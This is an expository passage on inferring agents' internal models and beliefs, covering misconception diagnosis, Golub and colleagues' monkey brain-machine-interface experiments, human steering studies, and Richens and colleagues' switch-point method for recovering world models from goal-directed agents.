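The posterior compares the candidates only with each other, so one of them can look nearly certain even if all of them are wrong. Suppose a student holds a belief that isn't on the list and, because of it, makes the same move fifty times in a row. The correct model gives this move a probability of 0.25 each time, and the one misconception on the list gives it 0.3. Neither predicts the student well, but the likelihood ratio is $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. Even with prior odds of 9 to 1 against it, the misconception has a posterior probability of 99.9%, and a teacher who trusted this diagnosis would try to correct a belief the student doesn't have.

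Collecting more actions of the same kind increases the false confidence. The posterior converges on the candidate that gives the student's actions the highest average log-probability, even if that candidate predicts them poorly.

This problem was unlikely to arise in the spaceship experiment because the participants knew in advance what kinds of effect a button could have. The experiment's 73% accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well the method performs when people can believe things the researchers haven't thought of.

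An observer can detect the problem by checking how a student with the winning belief would behave. In the example, such a student would make the move about 15 times in fifty, give or take 3, but the real student made it every time. The observer could also add a candidate that assumes no beliefs, only that the student makes the move at some constant rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely in advance. Fifty moves in a row then have a probability of 1 in 51, compared with less than $10^{-26}$ under the misconception. A candidate that chooses at random among four actions would not expose the problem, because it gives the move a probability of only 0.25 and so fits worse than the misconception.

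Very low estimates of $\beta$ are another warning sign. LaMar points out that a student who acts sensibly on a misconception can choose the right action less often than chance. When that happens, the best-fitting $\beta$ is zero if the correct model is the only candidate and $\beta$ can't be negative. For example, suppose the correct model makes option A worth 1 more than option B, and the student picks B 80% of the time. The observer would conclude that the student is guessing, although the choices are fairly consistent. If the observer allowed negative values, the estimate would be about −1.4, a clear sign that the student sees the problem differently.

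But a low $\beta$ has other possible causes. In the algebra experiments, it could mean that someone often gave up before reaching a solution. And if a wrong candidate fits fairly well, $\beta$ may look normal.

Steps that no candidate can explain are more direct evidence that the list is incomplete. The algebra model left fewer than 2% of steps unexplained, which is encouraging, but it can explain many odd results as arithmetic errors, so an unlisted misconception could look like poor arithmetic.

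Once a check fails, someone has to think of a better candidate. *AutoToM* (2025) presents a system that automates part of this work by proposing a model of an agent's beliefs and goals and then repeatedly adjusting it. The observer should test any new candidate on a task that wasn't used to design it, since a belief invented to explain fifty recorded moves will fit those moves.

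## Estimating an internal model when feedback is delayed

The methods described so far assume that the agent knows its current state when it acts. An agent that moves quickly often doesn't, because it takes time to process what it sees. It has to use its internal model of the dynamics to predict the current state from what it last saw and what it has done since. If that model is wrong, the agent misjudges both its current state and what its next action will do.

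Suppose someone drives a toy car by remote control and watches it on a video feed that is three steps old. The picture shows the car 12 metres from a line where it should stop. Each unit of push moves the car 1 metre, but the driver believes it moves the car 1.5 metres. The driver has pushed by 2 in each of the three steps since the picture. The car has therefore moved 6 metres, but the driver thinks it has moved 9 and has 3 left. The driver pushes by 2 once more, expecting the car to reach the line, and it stops 4 metres short. With live video, the driver would have seen that 6 metres were left and pushed by 4, and the car would have stopped only 2 metres short.

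If the driver expects $g$ metres from each unit of push, the last push satisfies $2g=12-6g$, which gives $g=1.5$. The belief $g$ appears on both sides because it determines both how far the driver expects the push to move the car and where the driver thinks the car is. An observer who ignores the delay would divide the 6 metres left by the push of 2 and wrongly infer that the driver expects 3 metres from each unit. Real agents are also noisy, and the observer can't see their predictions, so the observer has to estimate the predictions and the beliefs together.

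### Moving a cursor with brain activity

Golub and colleagues published a method for this problem in 2013, and in 2015 they presented a fuller version called internal model estimation. They applied it to monkeys using a brain-machine interface, a system that turns brain activity directly into the movement of a device.

In the 2015 study, two rhesus monkeys, A and C, each had 96 electrodes in the arm area of the motor cortex. Every 33 milliseconds, a computer counted the electrical pulses from about 26 neurons or small groups of neurons in monkey A and 39 in monkey C, and converted the counts into a velocity for a cursor on a screen. A target appeared at one of 16 places around the centre, and the monkey earned water by moving the cursor onto it and briefly holding it there. The monkeys succeeded almost every time and took less than a second on average to reach the target.

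The cursor is easier to study than an arm because the experimenters chose its real dynamics, recorded all the neural activity that moved it, and knew that the monkey could follow it only by sight. Electrodes pick up only some of the neurons that move an arm, and a monkey can feel its arm as well as see it.

Golub and colleagues measured the delay by timing how long a new target took to affect the recorded activity, which was 100 milliseconds in monkey A and 133 in monkey C. Golub, Yu and Chase had found a similar delay in *Internal Models Engaged by Brain-computer Interface Control* (2012). They hid the cursor until it left a circle around the centre, and the monkey began to correct its aim about 130 milliseconds after the cursor appeared. In monkey A's task, a cursor that needed a second to reach the target would travel 8.5 millimetres in 100 milliseconds, slightly more than its radius.

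The monkeys seemed to compensate for the delay. Both monkeys' commands pointed closest to the target when drawn from roughly where the cursor was at that moment. If the monkeys had aimed from the last position they had seen, their commands should have pointed closest to the target when drawn from that old position. Golub and colleagues had not yet estimated the monkeys' own mapping from activity to movement, so this test used the experimenters' mapping in its place.

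### The hidden predictions

The real cursor follows a linear equation:

$$x_t=A\,x_{t-1}+B\,u_t+b$$

Here $x_t$ is the cursor's position and velocity at step $t$, $u_t$ is the neural activity, and $A$, $B$ and $b$ are numbers set by the experimenters. The monkey's internal model has the same form but its own numbers:

$$\tilde x_t=\tilde A\,\tilde x_{t-1}+\tilde B\,u_t+\tilde b$$

The monkey's prediction of the cursor's state is $\tilde x_t$. The matrix $\tilde A$ describes how the monkey expects the cursor to keep moving, $\tilde B$ describes how it expects its neural activity to push the cursor, and $\tilde b$ is a constant offset. Since the two equations have the same form, a researcher using the method can also conclude that the monkey's model is correct.

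The method assumes the monkey knows how velocity changes position, so it estimates only the part of the model that predicts velocity. With 26 neurons, that part has 58 parameters, 52 of which describe the neurons' effects on velocity in two dimensions.

At each step, the prediction starts from the last state the monkey could have seen. With a delay of three steps, that state is $x_{t-3}$, and the observer gets $\tilde x_t$ by applying the second equation three times, using the activity recorded since then. Golub and colleagues draw this prediction as a short line, called a whisker, from the last visible position to where the monkey thinks the cursor is now. They draw a new whisker at each step because newer feedback has become available.

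The known goal enters through an assumption about aim:

$$G=\tilde p_t+\alpha_t\,\tilde v_t+r_t$$

Here $G$ is the target's position, $\tilde p_t$ and $\tilde v_t$ are the predicted position and velocity, $\alpha_t$ is any non-negative number, and $r_t$ is random error. In words, the monkey tries to send the cursor straight to the target from where it thinks the cursor is. Because $\alpha_t$ can differ at every step, the equation does not constrain the monkey's intended speed.

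Golub and colleagues defend the assumption of straight aim by noting that the cursor moved straight to the target on average. In other tasks, it is less obvious which aim to assume. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2023) try to infer which control objective people and monkeys use in a task that can be performed with different ones.

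The observer knows the target, the neural activity and the real path of the cursor, but neither the monkey's predictions nor its internal model. Golub and colleagues estimate both with expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for models with hidden variables. It starts from a guess at the internal model and alternates between two steps:

- **Expectation:** Given the current guess, compute a probability distribution over the monkey's hidden predictions. The most probable whiskers are a compromise between following the guessed model and pointing at the target.
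- **Maximisation:** Given that distribution, find the values of $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$, $\tilde b$, the $\alpha_t$ and the amounts of noise that fit best. These become the new guess.

Golub and colleagues usually ran 5,000 rounds, or fewer if the estimates settled sooner. Because all the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the expectation step has an exact solution. The 2013 version predicted only the cursor's position and estimated the delay from the same data. The 2015 version added velocity and fixed the delay at the measured value.

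### How much of the error the fitted models explained

Golub and colleagues tested a fitted model on trials that they had not used to fit it, without giving it the target positions. A whisker in these trials depended only on the last visible state, the recorded activity and the fitted model, so nothing forced it to point at the target. They then compared the angle by which the real cursor's heading missed the target with the same angle for the cursor in the monkey's prediction.

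The fitted models explained about 65% of the cursor's errors (70% in monkey A and 59% in monkey C). In some trials the cursor wandered as if the monkey had stopped trying, but the whiskers still pointed at the target. On this reading, the monkey's commands were sensible given how it believed the cursor worked.

A fixed belief can be right at one moment and wrong at the next. Suppose two neurons drive a cursor to the right at a speed equal to the total number of times they fire, but the monkey's internal model counts the first neuron double and ignores the second. If each neuron fires three times, the cursor moves at 6, as the monkey expects. If the first fires five times and the second once, the cursor still moves at 6, but the monkey expects 10. If the first fires once and the second five times, the cursor again moves at 6, but the monkey expects 2.

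The fitted models also helped to explain why users of such interfaces have trouble controlling speed. According to the models, the monkeys intended the cursor to move more slowly than it did while they held it still before a trial, and faster than it did when it was halfway to the target. In one example, neurons that were active together pushed the cursor in similar directions in the internal model, but in reality they pushed partly against each other, so the cursor moved more slowly than intended. Because the models were fitted without any assumptions about speed, these results are a partly independent check on them.

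Golub and colleagues also grouped all moments by intended speed and found that the cursor was too fast when the intended speed was low and too slow when it was high. This is weaker evidence, because any two imperfectly correlated measurements show this pattern when one of them defines the groups. The comparison between holding and moving doesn't have this problem, because it groups moments by the stage of the trial.

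### Other explanations for the fit

A fitted model could have an unfair advantage because it smooths the monkey's intended velocity over time, and a monkey's intentions change slowly. To check this, Golub and colleagues removed the influence of earlier velocities, so each predicted velocity depended only on the neural activity in that step. These "neural-only" models still explained 54% of the errors in monkey A and 46% in monkey C, compared with a cursor that was also unsmoothed. Most of the improvement therefore came from $\tilde B$, the monkey's presumed belief about how its neural activity moves the cursor.

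The models had so many adjustable numbers that they might also have been fitting noise. To test this, Golub and colleagues shuffled the part of the neural activity that has no effect on the cursor, leaving every cursor movement unchanged. In the two-neuron example, this would mean scrambling the difference between the two counts while keeping their sum. Models fitted to the shuffled data did no better than the real mapping, and sometimes worse.

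In the paper's published reviews, one referee suggested that the monkeys might know the mapping but find some patterns of activity hard to produce. Golub and colleagues responded by showing that the monkeys had moved the cursor in every direction, with gaps between directions typically below a quarter of a degree. This rules out the possibility that the monkeys couldn't produce some directions, but not that some were harder than others.

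Another objection was that the noise in different neurons is correlated, and an estimated internal model might do well only because it cancels the shared noise. Golub and colleagues simulated monkeys with a correct internal model by taking the average activity for each of 32 directions and adding noise drawn from the real recordings. The noise increased the errors by about the same amount under the real mapping and the estimated internal models. The simulated activity also matched the real mapping better than it matched the estimated models, the opposite of the result for the monkeys' recorded activity.

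Golub and colleagues also tried a simpler model in which the monkey aims from the last position it has seen. The commands that this model inferred pointed closest to the target from more recent positions than that, which contradicts the model's assumption. But models with no tracking of the cursor predicted the data about as well as those with full prediction. A small change in the starting position hardly changes the direction to a distant target. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how the monkeys' activity related to their aim, but much weaker evidence about how they predicted the cursor's position during the delay.

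The hardest objection to answer is that the fitted model may just be a better decoder, the mapping that the experimenters should have found during calibration. Any mapping that reads the target's direction from neural activity better than the interface's actual mapping will seem to explain errors, whatever the monkey expects the cursor to do. Golub and colleagues agreed that driving the cursor with the fitted model might improve the monkeys' control, and left this for future experiments.

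### After the experimenters changed the mapping

If the fitted models describe beliefs, they should change as the monkey learns. In 36 experiments, after monkey A had made about 170 successful movements, the experimenters changed the direction in which some neurons pushed the cursor. In 20 of these experiments, they rotated the pushes of half the neurons by 60 degrees. Golub and colleagues repeatedly fitted the internal model to the latest 48 trials. The fitted model moved gradually towards the new mapping, and back towards the original one when the experimenters restored it.

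The 2012 experiment shows roughly how fast the monkey learned. For the first 48 trials after a change in the mapping, the monkey's activity suited the old mapping better than the new one. By trial 80 it suited the new mapping better, and it was still changing after 240 trials. For this comparison, Golub and colleagues simply assumed that the monkey had believed in the old mapping before the change.

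These results are consistent with the monkey revising a belief, but they don't prove that it did. The monkey has to change its neural activity to hit targets under a new mapping, and a decoder fitted to the new activity would change as well.

The results also show that whether beliefs can be assumed stable depends on the period studied. A single model fitted to all the trials after a change would have blended several stages of learning. People can learn just as quickly. *Simplified internal models in human control of complex objects* (2024) reviews research in which people reaching for a target learn, within one experiment, to cancel a force that pushes their arm off course. Before the change, by contrast, monkey A's fitted model was stable but still wrong. Golub and colleagues suggest that the monkey's errors were too rare to make further learning worthwhile.

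### What the cursor's path could not reveal

These results all relied on neural recordings. To test whether behaviour alone would have been enough, Golub and colleagues replaced the neural activity with the cursor's velocity and fitted the models again. The new models did not explain the cursor's errors. The models' errors were about as large as the cursor's, and sometimes larger.

In the two-neuron example, the cursor moves at a speed of 6 in all three cases, so an observer who sees only the cursor can't tell whether the monkey expected 2, 6 or 10. A model fitted to velocity alone can only represent an intended movement that differs from the actual one by a fixed stretch and rotation, and the monkeys' mistakes were more complex than that.

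Before the mapping changed, the cursor's errors to one side of the target roughly balanced those to the other, so they would have looked like clumsiness to an observer. The driver on the ice errs in one direction because the driver is wrong about a single number that always has the same effect, but a monkey that is wrong about dozens of neurons can err in every direction. Unbiased errors therefore don't show that an agent's beliefs are correct.

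Despite this failure, it may still be possible to infer beliefs from behaviour in other settings. The fit to cursor velocity used the same movement as both the command and its result, but in a car or a video game, the observer can record the pedal or the key separately from what happens next. The failure with the monkeys is mainly a reason for caution when the observer sees only the result of a command and the agent could have produced that result with many different commands.

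### People steering to a remembered place

Outward behaviour can be enough to estimate an agent's internal model when the agent is likely to be wrong about only one number and the experimenter varies that number. In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) asked fifteen people to steer through a virtual landscape with a joystick and stop at a target they had seen for one second. The landscape had no landmarks, so participants had to keep track of their own position. Nobody told them how close they had come to the target. Each participant completed about 1,450 trials.

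From trial to trial, the researchers changed the time constant $\tau$, which sets how slowly the speed responds to the joystick. At 0.6 seconds, the joystick more or less controls speed, as on a normal road. At 3 seconds it mostly controls acceleration, as on an icy one. If $u_t$ is the joystick's position and $v_t$ the speed, then

$$v_{t+1}=e^{-\Delta t/\tau}\,v_t+\beta\,u_t$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\beta$ sets the strength of the joystick. The participants did not fully adapt. For a given target, they travelled further when the time constant was larger. The correlation between the time constant and the error in distance was 0.36 when participants could see the ground moving, and 0.52 when they sat in the dark and could only feel the motion of their seat.

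Stavropoulos and colleagues assumed that the participants were trying to stop at the place they remembered, but misjudged the time constant. In their model, a participant's estimate of $\tau$ is a compromise between a prior expectation, which stays the same throughout, and the evidence from the current trial. The model has two free parameters in each sensory condition, the prior's expected value and the ratio $\lambda$ of the prior's spread to that of the evidence. For any values of these parameters, they could feed the recorded joystick movements through the believed dynamics and calculate where the participant thought they had stopped. They chose the values that brought these believed stopping points closest to the participant's average stopping point for each target.

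The ratio $\lambda$ was 0.30 in the dark, 1.02 with vision and 0.80 with both kinds of information. These ratios give the evidence a weight of $\lambda^2/(1+\lambda^2)$ on a logarithmic scale, or about 8%, 51% and 39%. Someone who expected a time constant of 1.8 seconds when the actual one was 3 seconds would therefore act as if the time constant were about 1.9 seconds in the dark and 2.3 seconds with vision.

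Under these estimated beliefs, the correlation between errors and time constants disappeared. The researchers had chosen the parameters to make the errors small, however, so the failure of several rival models is better evidence. A model in which participants assumed the same time constant on every trial fitted about as well in the dark but much worse when they could see. Two models in which participants carried over the time constant from an earlier trial could not explain their errors in the dark, and a model in which they reacted to what they sensed without estimating the dynamics could not either.

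Monkeys can perform similar tasks. *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* (2022) found that both monkeys and people adapted when the experimenters changed how strongly the joystick affected speed. In *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* (2024), macaques also had to steer with fifty times fewer visual cues to their motion, which forced them to rely more on what they had learned about the joystick. Sparse cues, like delays, should make an agent's internal model easier to infer because the agent can't quickly correct its predictions by looking.

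### Following a moving target

An agent may also be wrong about how things move by themselves. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) reanalysed data from three people who used a mouse to follow a blob on a screen. The blob moved at random, and each step was independent of the last. In the paper's model, a person could wrongly believe that the blob also had a velocity that carried it onwards. A person who believes this will tend to overshoot and then have to come back.

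Two of the three people behaved as if the blob had a velocity. Straub and Rothkopf compared the model with mistaken beliefs to three simpler ones in which people's beliefs were correct, using a measure that gives each model a weight between 0 and 1 and takes its complexity into account. The model with mistaken beliefs received a weight above 0.98 for all three people. It also reproduced how the mouse's velocity followed the blob's over time, with a correlation of 0.86 between model and data, compared with 0.61 for the simplest model. The simplest model also leaves out the noise in people's movements and the effort of moving, so that gap can't be attributed to mistaken beliefs alone.

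The result was more mixed in a second experiment, in which three people followed a target with a finger. A model in which people have mistaken beliefs fitted two of them best, but a model with correct beliefs best fitted the third. The goal in this work is only partly fixed, because Straub and Rothkopf estimate how much each person dislikes effort as well as what that person believes.

*An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour* (2025) simulates a computer user who sees the screen 100 milliseconds late and uses an internal model to predict the current state before planning each movement, much as Golub and colleagues assume their monkeys do. With a perfect internal model, the simulated user would outperform people, so a realistic simulation needs somewhat imperfect predictions.

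*Internal models in active self-motion estimation* (2025) found that drivers take into account how predictably the steering changes, which suggests that they learn how strongly the wheel turns the car. The results could not show whether drivers were updating their belief about the steering itself or about how consistent it was. Two drivers might expect the same response from the wheel but trust that expectation to different degrees, and an observer who estimates only the expected response would infer the same internal model for both.

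## Setting goals to question a trained agent

In these experiments, the task fixed the monkeys' and drivers' goals in advance. Many artificial agents, however, accept a goal as an input, so an investigator can assign them goals designed to measure one particular belief. The investigator needs to observe only the agent's first move.

In the earlier gamble, the agent chooses between a safe payment and a risky option that pays 10 with probability $p$. If the agent never errs, a single choice gives only an upper or lower limit on its estimate of $p$. An investigator who controls the safe payment can narrow the estimate by raising the payment in steps of 0.1 until the agent takes it. If the agent still gambles when the safe payment is 5.0 but takes the payment at 5.1, it believes that $p$ is between 0.50 and 0.51. *Math for AI safety* calls this the switch-point trick. It works best on perfectly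 consistent agents, whose choices reveal the least when an observer can only watch.

### Counting successes instead of paying money

Richens and colleagues apply the trick to agents that have no payments to compare and simply achieve a goal or fail. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal lists several of these in order, and its depth is the number of items on the list. An either-or goal offers several sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them.

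Suppose the agent is a driving program on an icy test track, and the investigator wants to know how likely it thinks hard braking is to stop the car before a line. In the notation used so far, $s$ is the car's approach to the line, $a$ is hard braking, $s'$ is a stop in time, and $p$ is the probability of that transition. The car starts out parked. The algorithm then has five steps:

1. Choose a number of attempts $N$ and a second action $b$, such as gentle braking.
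2. Write a low goal and a high goal for some threshold $k$. For the low goal, the program must open with $a$ and then make $N$ attempts at the transition, of which at most $k$ succeed. For the high goal, it must open with $b$ and then make $N$ attempts, of which more than $k$ succeed.
3. Ask the program to achieve either goal, and record only its first action. Since the car is parked, braking hard or gently has no effect except to commit the program to one of the goals.
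4. Raise $k$ from 0 until the program first opens with $a$. This value is the switch point $k^*$.
5. Estimate $p$ as $k^*/N$.

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for reaching $s$ and taking $a$ and one for the outcome. The opening move adds one more, so $N$ attempts need a depth of $2N+1$.

The method assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The car can then always return for another attempt, so the rest of the track doesn't affect the program's chances. Only the number of successes matters, and it follows a binomial distribution. An optimal agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so it switches at the median number of successes, which is within one of $Np$.

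With ten attempts and a probability of 0.3, the program has a 38% chance of at most two successes and a 62% chance of more than two, so it opens with gentle braking when $k$ is 2. When $k$ is 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it opens with hard braking. The switch point is 3 and the estimate is 0.3. (The published pseudocode subtracts a half from $k^*$ first, which would give 0.25 here but matters little when $N$ is large.)

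The investigator can find the switch point faster by halving the range of possible thresholds each time, which takes about seven questions for 100 attempts. Repeating this for every transition recovers the agent's whole model. With passive data, even a small grid could require 48 tasks, because each task involved many beliefs, whereas each question here concerns only one. The method also needs no access to the agent's internal workings, so the investigator can use it on a program whose code is private.

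### How accurate the estimate must be

The main theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that are competent but not perfect. The failure rate $\delta$ measures how far the agent may fall short. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. If the agent never randomises and can see the state it is in, the error is bounded by

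$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

At a depth of 100 and a true probability of 0.3, the estimate is within about 0.065 of the truth if the agent's failure rate is zero, and within about 0.092 if it is one half.

A high failure rate adds little error to the estimate because it lets the agent choose the less likely goal only when the two goals are fairly close in probability. In the example with ten attempts, an agent with a failure rate of one half may choose the less likely goal if it is at least half as likely as the other, which is true only when $k$ is 2 or 3. The switch point must therefore be 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate is off by at most 0.1. The theorem's bound for this case is 0.2, twice the largest possible error.

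The theorem gives much weaker guarantees about rare events. A depth of 100 allows 49 attempts. If a transition has a probability below about 1.4%, all 49 attempts will probably fail, and the estimate is zero even for a perfect agent. An agent could be wrong about such a transition by a factor of ten and still answer every question correctly.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that the method can't be extended to short-sighted agents, which are competent only at goals they must achieve with their next move. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve each goal. If all actions had identical consequences, every choice would be equally good, whatever those consequences were. Any pattern of choices is therefore compatible with any value of a given transition probability.

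In the gamble, one-step choices revealed a probability only because the investigator knew what the safe option was worth. When a short-sighted agent can only be told which states to reach, the investigator has no such reference point, since the probabilities of all the agent's actions are unknown. Longer goals provide one, because they set a transition's successes against its failures.

### Tests on agents that break the assumptions

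For their experiments, Richens and colleagues used a simpler version of the algorithm, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If $p$ is 0.3, ten failures in a row have a probability of 2.8%, two successes in a row 9%, and three successes in a row 2.7%. An agent offered ten failures or $k$ successes therefore prefers the successes when $k$ is 2 and the failures when $k$ is 3. Those two choices imply that $p$ is between about 0.25 and 0.30.

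The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, each with at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned a model of the environment from 500 to 10,000 random steps and planned with it. The algorithm had access only to the agents' choices. The table shows the error in the recovered probabilities, averaged over ten agents for each amount of training.

| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
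|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The average error still fell as they became competent at deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) has since proved a bound for agents that do well on average over a suitable family of goals, including agents that randomise. It also shows that such competence doesn't determine what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a car that slid over the line under hard braking would have stopped under gentle braking.

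Increasing the depth of the questions from 50 to 600 hardly reduced the errors, whereas training the agents more reduced them a lot. This is likely because the agents chose actions using their own learned models. Once the questions were deep enough, the algorithm recovered those models accurately, and most of the remaining error was in the models themselves.

### Real dynamics or internal dynamics

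The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. Such an agent can't be badly mistaken about any transition that the questions cover, so the recovered model must be close to the real dynamics. The theorem doesn't apply to the driver on the ice, who doesn't meet this assumption.

The same questions can measure a mistaken belief. Suppose the driving program believes that hard braking works with probability 0.7, when the real probability is 0.3, and it chooses perfectly given that belief. With ten attempts, it expects a median of seven successes, so it switches at 7 and the investigator's estimate is 0.7. The real probability doesn't affect this estimate, because the program chooses its first move before it has braked on the ice.

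The program does very badly in reality. Given the choice between at most six successes and more than six, it chooses more than six, to which it assigns a 65% chance. The real chance is about 1%, compared with 99% for the goal it rejected. So its failure rate is about 99%, and the theorem's bound is greater than one and therefore uninformative.

The variant of the theorem for subjective models covers this case. The algorithm and the error bound stay the same, but $\delta$ now measures how far the agent falls short according to its own model. The variant assumes less than classic results in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, which assume that the agent can consistently rank all the available actions. But its assumption is harder to check, because an investigator can measure how often the agent succeeds on the track but not how well it would do if its model were correct.

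The agent's model must also meet the theorem's other conditions, including that the agent can always return for another attempt. Suppose the program believes that hard braking works with probability 0.3, and that otherwise the car ends up in a ditch permanently. It considers any goal with two or more failures impossible, since no attempt can follow a failure. With ten attempts, it chooses the high goal at every threshold up to 8 and switches at 9, so the investigator would estimate its believed probability as 0.9 instead of 0.3.

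### Simpler questions and agents that randomise

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that questions with only two sequences, such as a run of successes against a run of failures, are enough. For agents that don't randomise and have a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate in the original theorem.

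However, agents would almost never achieve these goals. Fifty failures in a row, each with probability 0.7, happen about once in 56 million tries. Nobody could measure an agent's failure rate on such a goal by watching it try, and an agent that learned only by trial and error would have no experience of achieving it. The competence assumption is more plausible for agents that plan with an explicit model, like those in the experiments.

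Cifuentes also extends the original algorithm to agents that randomise, by checking which opening move the agent chooses with probability above one half. The failure rate must be below one half, because otherwise an agent could toss a coin between the two opening moves and then do its best. It would succeed half the time at every threshold, which is always at least half the best achievable chance, but its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser for agents that randomise. With 50 attempts, a true probability of 0.3 and no failures, it is 0.106, compared with 0.065 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

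The result holds even if the agent can't see what state it is in, which seems paradoxical. It holds because moving at random eventually brings the agent back to $s$, so the agent only has to judge which goal is more likely. It might achieve the goal without ever knowing it. The proof would no longer apply if the goals were about what the agent observes, or if the agent had limited time.

### Agents that are competent only in places

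For any fixed failure rate, the original bound shrinks to zero as goals get deeper. *World Models in Pieces* shows why an investigator can't count on an agent keeping its failure rate fixed. If an agent achieves some goal 90% as often as the best possible agent, it will achieve that goal seven times in a row less than half as often as the best agent, and this ratio approaches zero with more repetitions. An imperfect agent that chooses its moves from the current state and goal alone will therefore exceed any fixed failure rate on some deep enough goal.

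The paper instead looks for individual transitions where the agent is reliable. Each question gives the agent a choice between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r+1$, which yields a much tighter bound than the original method when the failure rate is low. With 50 attempts and a true probability of 0.3, the bound is 0.012 at a failure rate of 1%, compared with 0.065 for the original method. At a failure rate of 20%, the original bound is tighter, at 0.072 compared with 0.086.

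The difficulty is identifying the reliable transitions. The paper's filter computes the range of probabilities implied by the agent's choices and keeps a transition only if the real probability lies in that range. The investigator must therefore already know the real probability, and the low errors among the transitions that pass partly result from this selection. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, 26% of the tested transitions passed the strictest filter at a depth setting of 25, and only 3.2% passed at 400.

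The filter also throws out the transitions about which the agent is most clearly mistaken. These are where someone would first look for false beliefs, but a transition can also fail because the agent planned badly, and the paper draws no conclusions about the rejected transitions. The filter did pick out places where the agent was dependable. In a maze with 625 cells, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when the task relied on transitions that had passed, but often got stuck in loops when a similar task relied on transitions that had failed.

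### How many sampled actions are needed

If an agent never randomises, the investigator needs to ask each question only once. If it randomises, Cifuentes' method requires the exact probability of each opening move. Some programs output these probabilities, but with others the investigator sees only the action and has to estimate the probabilities by repeating the question. If the agent opens with hard braking 60% of the time, it takes about 100 repetitions before a 95% confidence interval typically excludes one half. At 51%, it takes nearly 10,000.

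*Math for AI safety* lists as open a version of this problem based on a related theorem that Richens and Everitt proved in 2024. In that theorem, the investigator changes the environment instead of the goal and tells the agent about each change. The extraction algorithm assumes unlimited exact queries. The open problem is to find how many sampled actions would recover the agent's causal model to a given accuracy, and how that number depends on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. The paper suggests starting with an environment that has only two variables.

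The problem is easier if the investigator assumes a soft-optimal policy with a known temperature. In the original gamble, 100 choices were enough under that assumption to give a standard error of about 0.02. A bound on the failure rate is a weaker assumption, because it doesn't specify how often the agent picks each move when two goals are almost equally good.

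## Predicting and correcting the agent's errors

An observer who has correctly inferred an agent's beliefs should be able to predict mistakes before the agent makes them. Suppose the driver on the icy road approaches the line at 15 m/s and starts braking 18.75 metres before it. A car that slows at a constant rate $d$ needs $v^2/2d$ metres to stop from a speed $v$, so the driver must expect a deceleration of 6 m/s². On the ice, the brakes achieve only 2 m/s², so the car needs 56.25 metres and stops 37.5 metres past the line.

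The observer can test the inferred belief on a stop from a different speed, but not on this stop, which it used to infer the belief. At 10 m/s, a driver who still expects a deceleration of 6 m/s² will start braking 8.3 metres before the line. The car will need 25 metres to stop, so it should overshoot the line by 16.7 metres.

### Wrong belief or slow reaction

A driver who judges the ice correctly but reacts 2.5 seconds late would also start braking 18.75 metres before the line, because the car covers 37.5 metres in that time. At 15 m/s the two drivers look identical. They differ at other speeds, because a delay causes an overshoot proportional to speed, while a wrong belief about deceleration causes one proportional to its square:

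$$\text{overshoot}=\frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{d_{\text{real}}}-\frac{1}{d_{\text{believed}}}\right)$$

A driver with an unsteady foot would miss the line on both sides.

| Speed | Expects 6 m/s², gets 2 | Reacts 2.5 seconds late | Unsteady foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 16.7 m too far | 25 m too far | No error on average |
| 15 m/s | 37.5 m too far | 37.5 m too far | No error on average |
| 20 m/s | 66.7 m too far | 50 m too far | No error on average |

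Someone may be both slow to react and mistaken about the dynamics. The overshoot divided by the speed equals the reaction delay plus a term proportional to speed, which comes from the mistaken belief. An observer can therefore estimate both the delay and the effect of the mistake from repeated stops at two speeds.

Changing the road is another way to tell them apart. On a dry road where the brakes achieve 8 m/s², a driver who still expects 6 m/s² would stop 4.7 metres short of the line, while the late driver would still overshoot it by 37.5 metres.

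These predictions apply to the driver's next stop, and less well to later ones. In the psychologist Brett Fajen's research on braking, participants partly adjusted to changed brakes after a single trial. If the driver's expectation moved halfway to the true value, from 6 to 4 m/s², the next overshoot at 15 m/s would be 28.1 metres.

Stavropoulos and colleagues attributed people's errors in their steering experiment to a wrong belief about the joystick. They used the direction of the errors to rule out another explanation, that people become less sure of their position as they travel. This growing uncertainty makes people stop short, whereas a sluggish joystick tended to make them go too far. The researchers also replayed people's joystick movements under the time constants of other trials to calculate where they would have stopped if they had not adapted at all. People's real stopping points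 were much closer to the calculated ones in the dark than when they could see the ground moving.

### What a wrong belief costs

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how much reward an agent can lose by planning with a wrong model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent's beliefs about any action in any state put at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability on the wrong next states. For any fixed policy, the return under the agent's beliefs then differs from the real return by at most

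$$\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

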